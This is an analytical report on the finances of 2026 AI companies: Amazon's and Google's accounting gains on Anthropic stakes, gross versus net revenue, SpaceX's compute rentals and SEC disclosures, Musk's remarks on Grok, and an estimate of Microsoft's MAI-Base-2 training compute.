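Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon bought $8 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. It then bought $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reported that the 2023 and 2024 notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, well below the listing price of $83. Amazon has converted only some of its notes. It can convert more only while its stake is at or below 12 percent, a limit it could have waived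 for the listing but did not. Full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6 percent and add about $128 billion at the listing price, so the 14.6 percent figure omits much of what Amazon stands to gain.

In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion provided immediately and the other $30 billion subject to conditions. A separate agreement from March let Google buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price, and any purchase reduced the amount still available under a linked financing agreement. Google bought the full $10 billion in a $26 billion private sale. All the other buyers were also chip or cloud companies, including Nvidia, which also bought $10 billion.

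Anthropic must pay Amazon and Google the minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the capacity. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the figure for Google was $114.5 billion in the first version of the S-1, one week earlier. Even the higher figure excludes further Google chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost between $125 billion and $150 billion. The commitments to Amazon and Google make up about a quarter of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Its other suppliers include Microsoft and SpaceX.

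### How a funding round becomes profit

Suppose a supplier owns 14 percent of a private developer that investors last valued at $400 billion, and records the stake on its books at $56 billion. Investors in a new funding round then value the developer at $500 billion. If the whole $100 billion increase comes from a higher price per share, the stake is now worth $70 billion, and the supplier adds $14 billion to its pre-tax profit without selling any shares.

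Usually some of the increase is the new investors' money. If they put in $30 billion, and the $500 billion includes it, the old shares are worth $470 billion. The supplier's stake is then worth $65.8 billion, so its gain is $9.8 billion.

Amazon keeps changes in the value of its convertible Anthropic notes out of its profit until it converts them into shares. In the first quarter of 2026, it booked pre-tax gains of $16.8 billion on Anthropic. According to Nolan, Amazon attributed these gains to a February funding round, which valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and to the conversion of some notes. By early June, another round had raised the valuation to $965 billion.

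The second round had a much larger effect. Amazon's second-quarter net income was $62.6 billion, and its results included $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income, mainly from Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊第二季度净利润增长245% 投资Anthropic等大赚534亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report of the results. Amazon's operating income that quarter was $27.5 billion, so non-operating income made up about two-thirds of its pre-tax profit.

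Amazon (2026) reported that its third-quarter operating income rose to $28.1 billion from $17.4 billion a year earlier, while net income fell slightly, to $20.7 billion. Amazon explained that the year-earlier quarter had included $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic. It had no comparable gain this time. Someone looking only at net income would have concluded that Amazon's business had stalled, although the quarter was one of its best.

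In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon booked $62.9 billion of gains on private investments, mostly from Anthropic. The quarterly figures above total more than this, so they evidently include other items. In *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* (2026), the economist Dean Baker estimates that the rise in Anthropic's value produced roughly half of Amazon's income in those months.

Anthropic's contribution to the earnings of Alphabet, Google's parent company, is harder to assess. Lichtenberg writes that Alphabet has reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion on its private stake. Baker puts Alphabet's combined stock gains from Anthropic and SpaceX at $77 billion, about a third of its earnings over the past year. The two figures probably cover different periods or treat tax differently. Because Baker's figure includes SpaceX, Anthropic accounted for at most about a third of Alphabet's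 earnings over that year, if Baker's total is right.

In practical terms, Baker is concerned with the ratio of share price to earnings, which investors use to judge whether a stock is expensive. Amazon's reported ratio is 21, but he calculates that it would be close to 40 on profits from operations alone. Alphabet's would rise from about 15 to 20.

The same rise in price produced a loss at Anthropic. Anthropic had promised to issue shares at $2.09, and this liability grows with the value of the shares. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and attributed $72.4 billion of this to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Its operating loss was $693 million. The higher share price therefore added tens of billions of dollars to both Amazon's profit and Anthropic's loss, though neither company's business had changed by nearly that much.

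Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, Amazon and Google no longer have to wait for a funding round to revalue their stakes. Their shares are not listed, but they generally convert into ordinary listed shares when sold to an outsider, so the market price is the natural guide to their value. Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, 17 percent above the listing price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That increase of about $14 a share added roughly $27 billion to the value of Amazon's 1.94 billion shares, nearly as much as Amazon's operating income for the third quarter.

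### Gross and net revenue

Revenue is the most common measure of a developer's commercial progress, but developers that sell through cloud companies don't all count it the same way. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

The filings allow a rough estimate of the fee. Sales through cloud marketplaces made up 48 percent of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Anthropic's fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the same period, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites. If all of those fees were for marketplace sales, Anthropic paid at least 35 percent of its marketplace revenue in fees.

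Suppose a customer spends one dollar and Amazon keeps 35 cents. Under gross reporting, Anthropic records a dollar of revenue and 35 cents of cost. Under net reporting, it would record 65 cents of revenue. Its profit is the same either way. Anthropic reports gross revenue, so the fees appear among its costs.

Under US accounting rules, a company that controls the service before the customer receives it counts the whole price as revenue, and a company that only arranges the sale counts just its fee. If Anthropic controls the service, Amazon should count only its 35 cents.

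OpenAI's sales through Microsoft worked differently. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through Azure as its own service, and the revenue share that it paid until April 2026 was what OpenAI earned from the sale. The table assumes a share of 20 percent, for illustration:

| How a customer spends $1 | What the developer receives | What it reports as revenue |
|---|---|---|
| On either developer's model, bought directly | $1.00 | $1.00 |
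| On Claude, through Amazon's cloud | $0.65 | $1.00 |
| On an OpenAI model, through Azure, before the April 2026 amendment | $0.20 | $0.20 |

Two developers whose customers spend the same amount can therefore report very different revenue. The gap on Azure sales has probably widened since those payments stopped. A dollar that a customer spends on OpenAI's models through Azure may now add nothing to OpenAI's revenue, although it is still evidence of demand for them.

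Whether Anthropic reports revenue gross or net of fees makes a moderate difference. Its net revenue for the first half of 2026 would have been at most $13.6 billion, so the gross figure is at least 20 percent higher. Marketplaces supplied 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). While that share was rising, gross revenue would have grown faster than net revenue unless the fee rate fell. The share was 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48 percent a year earlier, so this effect has stopped.

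None of this is misreporting. Anthropic discloses the marketplace share and the fees, and the rules require a company that controls what it sells to report revenue gross. But ranking Anthropic and OpenAI by reported revenue does not show whose models customers spend more on or which developer receives more.

Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and some of that went to Amazon. Amazon can therefore earn both a fee on a sale and a margin on the compute, and it also owns a seventh of Anthropic.

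### What each company has reason to say

Amazon and Google gain when people believe that Anthropic is doing well. Each $1 rise in Anthropic's share price adds $1.94 billion to the value of Amazon's stake and $1.77 billion to Google's. Belief in Anthropic also helps it raise money to pay its bills. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19 percent of Amazon's outstanding cloud orders on 30 September. Spread evenly, the commitment comes to $11 billion a year, or 6 percent of Amazon's annualized cloud revenue of $184 billion at the time. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is relying partly on continued growth at Anthropic and other AI developers when he projects cloud growth of more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

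Google also briefly had a reason to prefer a low price, because it was about to buy shares. But a large shareholder usually wants the price to rise even when it is buying more. Google's $10 billion would have bought 135 million shares at $74, the middle of the range Anthropic first proposed, but bought only about 120 million at $83. The difference cost Google about $1.2 billion, while the extra $9 a share added nearly $15 billion to the value of the roughly 1.65 billion shares it already owned.

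Google also competes with Anthropic, selling Gemini to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. A convincing claim that Gemini is better than Claude would help Google's sales but might lower the value of its 13.4 percent stake in Anthropic. At the listing price, a 1 percent fall in Anthropic's value would cost Google about $1.5 billion on paper. Google will usually want to make the claim anyway, because it keeps all the profit from a Gemini customer, whereas a Claude customer brings it only a fee, some compute revenue and a minority interest in Anthropic's profit.

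Amazon has less reason to favor one developer. Its Bedrock service offers Claude alongside models from OpenAI, SpaceX and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai, so Amazon earns money whichever model customers choose. It also owns part of OpenAI. In its third-quarter results, Amazon praised the breadth of the selection and did not rank the models. Amazon would benefit most if customers thought that all the models were improving quickly and that no developer was far enough ahead to demand better terms.

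Outsiders should treat claims about AI progress in general differently from claims about whose model is best. Amazon, Google and Anthropic all benefit from the claim that AI is advancing fast, so none of them has much reason to dispute it when another makes it. Their agreement that progress is rapid is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected companies would be. But they compete over whose model is best, so each can be expected to look for errors in the others' claims. If Google conceded that Claude was better than Gemini at some task, that would be fairly strong evidence that it was, though a little weaker than the same concession from a rival that owned no shares in Anthropic.

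Anthropic has its own reasons to report progress. If Google ties its funding to revenue targets, Anthropic gets more of the money when it reaches them. Google can check part of Anthropic's revenue because it processes the sales made through its own cloud. But Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't tell whether they refer to gross or net revenue. If they refer to gross revenue, Anthropic could reach them sooner by selling more through cloud companies, even if it kept less of each dollar.

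The S-1 amendment of 2 November also contains a direct progress claim. In it, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of its models. The policy prescribes extra precautions once AI greatly speeds up AI research. The warning appears in the risk factors, where companies list what could go wrong, and omitting it might have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits. It is also likely to attract investors who want to own the first developer to reach that point, and it appeared two and a half weeks before the shares began trading. The claim is too vague to refute because "may imminently" fits almost any outcome.

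In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the original version of the filing errs in the opposite direction on safety. He says Anthropic presents self-improving AI as the core of its business plan but plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. His criticism is about emphasis, and he does not identify a false figure. It fits Anthropic's incentives, because buyers of shares would presumably welcome faster progress and be put off by talk of catastrophe.

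### Whether the investors fund their own sales

Baker published his criticism on 20 November 2026, the day after trading began. He argues that Amazon and Alphabet helped Anthropic pay for the compute it buys from them, both by supplying cash directly and by making other investors more confident about investing. He concludes that a substantial part of what Anthropic spends with the two companies comes from them, directly or indirectly. He adds that there is nothing wrong with investing in a promising startup that is also a customer.

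Amazon and Google have invested about $51 billion in Anthropic in total, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $231.3 billion with them. If Anthropic spent all of that investment on their compute, it would cover about 22 percent of the minimum, so the direct part of this argument is weaker than it sounds. The rest has to come from customers or other investors.

So far, revenue from customers has covered most of Anthropic's compute spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it had used very little of its investors' money. Anthropic's filing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as customers as well as sellers of its models, so some of its revenue comes from its own investors. The money from sales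 through cloud marketplaces, however, comes from the businesses that buy there.

Investors other than Amazon and Google have supplied most of Anthropic's capital. Amazon and Google provided about $41 billion, or 29 percent, of the $141 billion raised before the listing. The public offering then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The $26 billion private sale at the same time is better evidence for Baker's view, because every buyer was a chip or cloud company.

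Baker's case is stronger for the years ahead. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the 12 months from 30 September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It also has to pay salaries and other costs, so unless revenue keeps growing it will have to use its investors' money. The indirect part of his argument is difficult to test for any period, because nobody can observe how much other investors would have paid if Amazon and Google had not invested.

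Anthropic's arrangement with the chip company Broadcom fits the charge better than anything Baker cites, because it is designed for the supplier to finance its own sales. In March 2026, Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent for chips. According to Rijo, the notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which is added to the debt, and Anthropic can never draw the money in cash. By contrast, Amazon and Google gave Anthropic money that it could spend elsewhere, although it had also promised to spend a great deal with them.

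Defenders of these partnerships can also point to the limits on Amazon's and Google's control. All of the two companies' shares are non-voting, while a company that Anthropic's founders own has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Neither investor can use its shares to make Anthropic buy compute or exaggerate its progress. The concern about conflicting interests remains, however, because shareholders without votes gain just as much from a higher share price.

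The two companies also have influence that does not depend on votes. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own computing needs, or those of rival developers they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's, and may learn things about Anthropic that help them compete with it. It calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened a federal study of these partnerships when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

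Nobody has shown that Amazon, Google or Anthropic misreported Anthropic's progress, and neither Baker nor Khan alleges that they did. The gains on Anthropic's shares follow ordinary accounting rules, and Amazon identified Anthropic as the main source of its gains.

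## SpaceX, which rents computing power to the rivals of its own Grok model

SpaceX became both an AI developer and a supplier of computing power to other developers within a few months. In February 2026 it took over xAI, which develops Grok, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. In May SpaceX began renting data center capacity to Anthropic, a rival developer, and in early June it signed a similar contract with Google. A week later it listed its shares, in a sale that raised about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Investors therefore had to value SpaceX's AI business when its two largest rental contracts were weeks old.

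### The agreements with Anthropic and Google

Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic did not give a price, but SpaceX reported in its S-1 on 20 May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while capacity came into service. Either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Headlines gave the total over three years, as in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

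On 28 May Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, described a much shorter agreement on X, calling it a "180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the capacity back if compute became "super tight". The wording of 20 May, which Willison (2026) quoted, had no minimum period. On 1 June SpaceX added one, so that neither side could give notice in the first three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Musk was probably adding those three months to the 90 days' notice, which makes about 180 days. On those terms Anthropic had committed to at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure.

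The Google contract, signed on 5 June, is structured the same way. Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 chips, or about $30 billion in all. It could have ended the contract or taken fewer chips if SpaceX had missed a 30 September delivery deadline by more than a month. After 31 December 2026, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that Google's firm commitment is about $5.5 billion. By late November, according to Musk, Google was paying the full rate and wanted more capacity (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

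The firm parts of the two contracts come to about $13 billion. SpaceX later reported $14.1 billion of contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Because that is far below the contracts' combined headline value of $75 billion, SpaceX was presumably counting only the months that neither side could cancel.

Alphabet also owns SpaceX shares, so Google is SpaceX's customer and shareholder as well as a competitor of Grok. Google and the fund manager Fidelity together invested $1 billion in SpaceX in January 2015. Baker's estimate of Alphabet's stock gains combines SpaceX with Anthropic, so it doesn't show the size of the SpaceX stake. As a shareholder, Google gets back only a fraction of each dollar it pays in rent, so the stake gives it little reason to overpay. It does gain when other developers rent from SpaceX, and the largest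 of them is Anthropic, in which Google also owns shares.

### Why Colossus 1 was available

On the day SpaceX went public, Bloomberg reported that the company had rented out Colossus 1 after its own teams had trouble using it. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, summarizes the reported problems: signals took too long to travel between the Memphis site and two other campuses more than 10 miles away, the network equipment was aging, and the building held several generations of Nvidia chips, whereas the newer sites use a single generation.

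These faults matter most for training, where thousands of chips each do part of a step and then exchange results before any of them can start the next. A slow link or a slow chip can therefore delay them all. The faults matter less for answering users' requests, because a small group of similar chips in one building can handle each request. A site that is poor for training the next Grok could still be valuable to a developer with many users and too few chips.

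The rental prices are consistent with this account. Under the June terms, Anthropic paid about $3,850 a month per chip and Google about $8,360. Google may have received newer chips, or SpaceX may have been able to charge more by June.

SpaceX gave investors a more favourable account in its amended prospectus of 3 June, writing that it had enough capacity for its own models and Anthropic's needs, and that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. Both statements can be true even if Colossus 1 had disappointed its engineers. SpaceX's claim that it was the first company to deploy "a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster" is harder to reconcile with the Bloomberg report. Elsewhere in the prospectus, SpaceX wrote that Colossus and Colossus II "collectively" provided about one gigawatt. If reaching a gigawatt took both sites, the claim is true only if they could work together as one machine.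 Slow links between sites were one of the reported problems.

This progress claim is specific enough to test, unlike most of those in the prospectus. Someone with access to the network logs could check whether SpaceX had ever trained a model across a gigawatt of chips. But SpaceX did not define "coherent" in that passage and may have meant something looser, such as sites that each work as a single cluster. Misreporting is possible, but the public evidence does not establish it.

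### Rental as a share of revenue

Companies must disclose when a single customer accounts for 10% or more of their revenue, but they need not name the customer. SpaceX calls its largest customer "Customer B" and describes it as a buyer of computing power.

| Quarter of 2026 | SpaceX's revenue | AI segment's revenue | Revenue from Customer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $0.8 billion | None (rental began in May) |
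| Second | $7.8 billion | $2.6 billion | 19.5 percent, or $1.5 billion |
| Third | $14.6 billion | $7.6 billion | 34.5 percent, or $5.0 billion |

Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified Customer B as Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, notes that this puts Anthropic ahead of the US government, long SpaceX's main source of income. Anthropic's own accounts are consistent with the report, since they show that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*), and SpaceX received $5.03 billion from Customer B.

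SpaceX's AI segment made up 52 percent of its third-quarter revenue, but the segment includes Grok, the social network X and the coding tool Cursor as well as compute rental. Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, therefore overstates the rental share when reporting that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google. Google was still paying a reduced fee, so rental probably supplied somewhat more than the 34.5 percent that came from Customer B.

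Computing rental could soon bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, and Google pays $920 million a month. Together, these payments would come to about $12 billion a quarter, or roughly 56 percent of SpaceX's revenue if its other sales stay at their third-quarter level. Rental has also helped move the AI segment from an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the second quarter to its first profit in the third.

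### The SEC staff's question

SEC staff review a company's registration statement before it sells shares, and the company replies to their comments in letters that stay confidential until after the sale. In *Post-mortem*, Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026) counted 56 comments in the first of four rounds of SpaceX's review, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 listings.

On 29 May, the day after Musk's posts, the staff noted that SpaceX had revised the prospectus in response to an earlier comment, adding the Anthropic agreement's price of $1.25 billion a month. They asked what consideration SpaceX had given to filing the agreement itself. The prospectus described the contract, but filing it would have let investors read the text, apart from any redactions.

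SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes their answer at length. SpaceX argued that renting out compute was part of its ordinary business, and that a company need not file an ordinary business contract unless, among other exceptions, the company is "substantially dependent" on it. SpaceX said it was not dependent on the Anthropic contract in this sense because, if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" given the scarcity of compute, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. It also said that either side could leave on 90 days' notice, which it called "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement".

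SpaceX listed 11 days later without filing the agreements. The SEC released the letters on 13 July, a month after the listing, so people who bought shares in the sale could not have read the argument in them beforehand. They could read the prospectus, which presented the contract's payments of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 as part of a "dual monetization strategy". SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), a set of marketing materials, listed "selling compute and selling intelligence" among the company's plans for growth. To the SEC's staff, however, SpaceX stressed how easily the contract could end. Both descriptions were accurate, and the prospectus included the exit clause, but SpaceX gained from giving investors and the regulator a different emphasis.

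### What Anthropic later disclosed

Anthropic and SpaceX changed their agreements between May and October. The new terms became public on 26 October, when Anthropic filed its own S-1.

| Term | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's S-1, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December |
| Most that Anthropic could pay | About $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
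| End of the term | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| When either side can first give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

SpaceX had filed two quarterly reports in the meantime. In August it told investors that customers could generally cancel its cloud agreements on 90 days' notice after an initial period of "a number of months", wording that fits both the old terms and the new ones. In its third-quarter report, four days before Anthropic's filing, it reported no material change to that warning. Cape Fear Advisors found no SpaceX filing after the June prospectus that named Anthropic.

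SpaceX's filings disclosed that one compute customer supplied a third of its revenue and that such customers could leave at short notice. They did not identify that customer or disclose that the full monthly rate had risen about two and a half times, that the maximum had reached $120.5 billion, or that the customer could not give notice before January 2027. An investor who guessed the customer's identity could have worked out that the terms had probably changed, since $5.03 billion a quarter is $1.68 billion a month, well above the $1.25 billion in the prospectus.

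Much of the missing information was good news for SpaceX, so the company is unlikely to have hidden it deliberately. But it also showed that SpaceX would soon rely on one rival for far more of its revenue. Anthropic also told its investors that short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its long contracts, and that it plans to switch to long-term capacity as that becomes available. SpaceX shareholders would want to know that the company's largest customer regards this kind of purchase as temporary. If Anthropic had stayed private, these two facts might never have been disclosed.

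In July, Cape Fear Advisors expected SpaceX to report any material change to these contracts promptly, in the filing that US companies use for major events. SpaceX made ten such filings between its prospectus and the end of October, but the only new agreement it reported in them was its purchase of Cursor. A company generally has to report a change to a contract promptly only if the contract is outside its ordinary business or the company substantially depends on it. In its answer of 1 June, SpaceX had classed the agreements as ordinary, which probably explains why it did not announce the amendments. The classification also let it avoid filing the original agreements.

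### Whether SpaceX followed the rule

SpaceX has a good case that it followed the rule. The rule gives a contract to sell "the major part" of a company's products as an example of substantial dependence, and Anthropic has never supplied a majority of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX earned $18.7 billion in 2025, before it rented anything to Anthropic, and its Starlink internet service was profitable. It soon had a second large customer for its computing power, which supports its claim that others wanted the capacity. The prospectus also contained the price, the term and the exit clause, which investors needed most. A filed copy would probably have had its most sensitive passages blacked out, like the contracts that Amazon and Anthropic filed. The sale went ahead after the staff had a chance to object.

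The contract was worth $15 billion a year, equal to 80 percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Cape Fear Advisors, which discloses that it uses Anthropic's Claude in its research, argues that SpaceX could not treat the contract as central when selling shares and then treat it as ordinary when deciding what to file.

The exit clause is the weaker of SpaceX's two reasons. It does little to show independence, because a business that needs a customer is worse off if that customer can leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's argument therefore depends on its being able to find new tenants if Anthropic left. That was convincing in June, when compute was scarce, but it would be much less so in a downturn, when Anthropic would be most likely to leave and other developers least likely to want its space. Using the chips for Grok instead also looks like a weaker option for Colossus 1, if SpaceX's teams had already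 struggled to use it.

SpaceX probably met the rule in June, but it is harder to argue that it did so for the amended contracts. The exit that SpaceX emphasized to the staff now comes later, and at $3.1 billion a month Anthropic alone could supply more than 40 percent of revenue. Neither the staff's question nor Cape Fear's criticism is a finding that SpaceX misreported anything. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, has separately complained to the SEC about omissions concerning xAI. It argues that when employees left around the time of the merger, SpaceX should have examined whether xAI's assets had lost value.

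### Musk's statements about Grok

SpaceX had a strong incentive to praise Grok when it was selling shares. It estimated the market for AI at $26.5 trillion, with only 9 percent of that in infrastructure and most of the rest in business applications, so a buyer who accepted the estimate had to believe in SpaceX's models. SpaceX called Grok "one of the world’s most advanced frontier models" and wrote that it had reached the frontier on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of expert-written science questions, within two years of its first release, faster than other leading developers had reported. Measuring speed from first release favors latecomers, who can learn from methods that earlier developers had to invent. The claim may well be true, but it is of little use for judging how Grok compares with its rivals now.

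On 10 November 2026, however, Musk said that Grok 4.8, which SpaceX had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

The remark can be read as an admission against interest, because SpaceX sells Grok and was telling customers choosing between the two models that Claude was better. Executives rarely say that a product they are about to release is worse than a rival's unless it is true. Customers would also soon be able to compare the models themselves and would have noticed if SpaceX had exaggerated Grok's abilities.

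Musk's praise can also be read as a supplier praising a customer. Anthropic appears to have paid SpaceX $5.0 billion in the third quarter, while everything else in the AI segment, including Grok, X and Cursor, brought in about $2.6 billion. SpaceX gains if Anthropic prospers and keeps renting, and Musk spoke nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) notes that he had once called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", though he was criticizing its character rather than its abilities.

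As Anthropic's landlord, SpaceX had less to gain from Musk's endorsement than the payments suggest, because Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and hardly needed the endorsement to pay its rent. The remark more likely helped by reassuring SpaceX's own shareholders. If Claude is the better model, renting scarce chips to Anthropic looks like a sensible use of them. Musk raised the same trade-off later in November, warning that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities, according to Udinmwen. At the June price, reserving 100,000 chips for Grok would cost SpaceX about $385 million a month in lost rent.

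The two readings differ mainly over Musk's motive, and the remark could be accurate under either. SpaceX's internal comparisons from before 10 November, or independent tests after the release, would show whether Grok 4.8 was worse, but not why Musk said so. The rent probably influenced him if he concedes that a rival's model is better only when its developer rents from SpaceX, and probably had little to do with it if he is equally willing to concede this about other developers' models.

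Until then, outsiders can reasonably accept the ranking but give the concession less weight than they would have before May, when SpaceX was not yet earning money from Anthropic. The prediction about Grok 5 deserves more doubt because it supports SpaceX's share price and Musk loses little if it is wrong.

SpaceX's use of its own chips will be better evidence of what it believes about Grok 5. The deadline for the prediction falls between 10 January and 10 February 2027, and SpaceX can first give Anthropic notice in January. Taking back capacity to train or run Grok could cost SpaceX up to $3.1 billion a month, and it would be unlikely to give that up for a model it expected to lose. Renting more chips to Google instead would suggest less confidence in Grok, though SpaceX might also do so because it needs the cash or has built more capacity than it can use.

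## Microsoft's claim to have beaten an OpenAI model with a quarter of the computing power

In October 2026, a few weeks before Musk ranked his tenant's model above Grok, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reportedly told staff that Microsoft had overtaken OpenAI, a developer it partly owns. He said a new Microsoft model was better than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had taken a quarter as much compute to train. Both claims are specific enough to be tested in principle. Outsiders can roughly estimate how much compute Microsoft used, but they have almost no information about how much OpenAI used.

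### What Microsoft published and what Suleyman told staff

A developer first *pretrains* a model by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a *base model*, which the developer turns into a usable product through further training, called *post-training*. On 15 October, Microsoft AI (2026), the unit Suleyman runs, announced that it had finished pretraining a base model called MAI-Base-2. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only about 80 billion of those parameters for any one token.

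Suleyman spoke to staff later that day, and Business Insider reported his remarks. The table draws on Ehsan's *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (2026) and 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider report.

| Subject | Microsoft's announcement | Suleyman's reported remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September 2026 | A quarter of the compute OpenAI used |
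| OpenAI's model | No comparison | MAI-Base-2 did better than the base model behind GPT-5.6 in private tests of prediction |
| DeepSeek's model | 4 to 12 times as efficient to pretrain as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | One-twelfth of the computation of a DeepSeek model he did not name |
| Release | Post-training under way; no date, price or public benchmark | None reported |

Microsoft can be held to the statements in the first column because investors and customers may rely on them. It declined to comment on those in the second. For DeepSeek, staff heard only the most favorable figure in the range Microsoft had published that morning.

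### Estimating the compute

Microsoft gave enough detail for a rough estimate of its own compute, which can be calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved.

Thirty-eight days is 3.28 million seconds. For a rack of 72 GB200 processors, Nvidia lists a speed of 360 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. (A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second.) That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips half the multiplications and that developers seldom use in pretraining. Without it, the rack's top speed is 180 petaflops, or 2.5 per processor. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach 40 percent of top speed:

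16,000 × 3.28 million × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 5.3 × 10²⁵ operations

By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Dividing 5.3 × 10²⁵ operations by 6 × 80 billion gives about 110 trillion tokens of training text.

The chip count is ambiguous because Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module that holds two of these processors. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* describes the 16,000 chips as GPUs, which suggests single processors. Microsoft could also have done much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' top speed.

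| Assumptions | Operations | Tokens implied |
|---|---|---|
| Single processors, 16-bit, 40 percent of top speed | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 109 trillion |
| The same at 20 percent | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 55 trillion |
| The same at 50 percent | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 137 trillion |
| Two processors per chip, or 8-bit arithmetic, at 40 percent | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 219 trillion |
| Both, at 40 percent | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 438 trillion |

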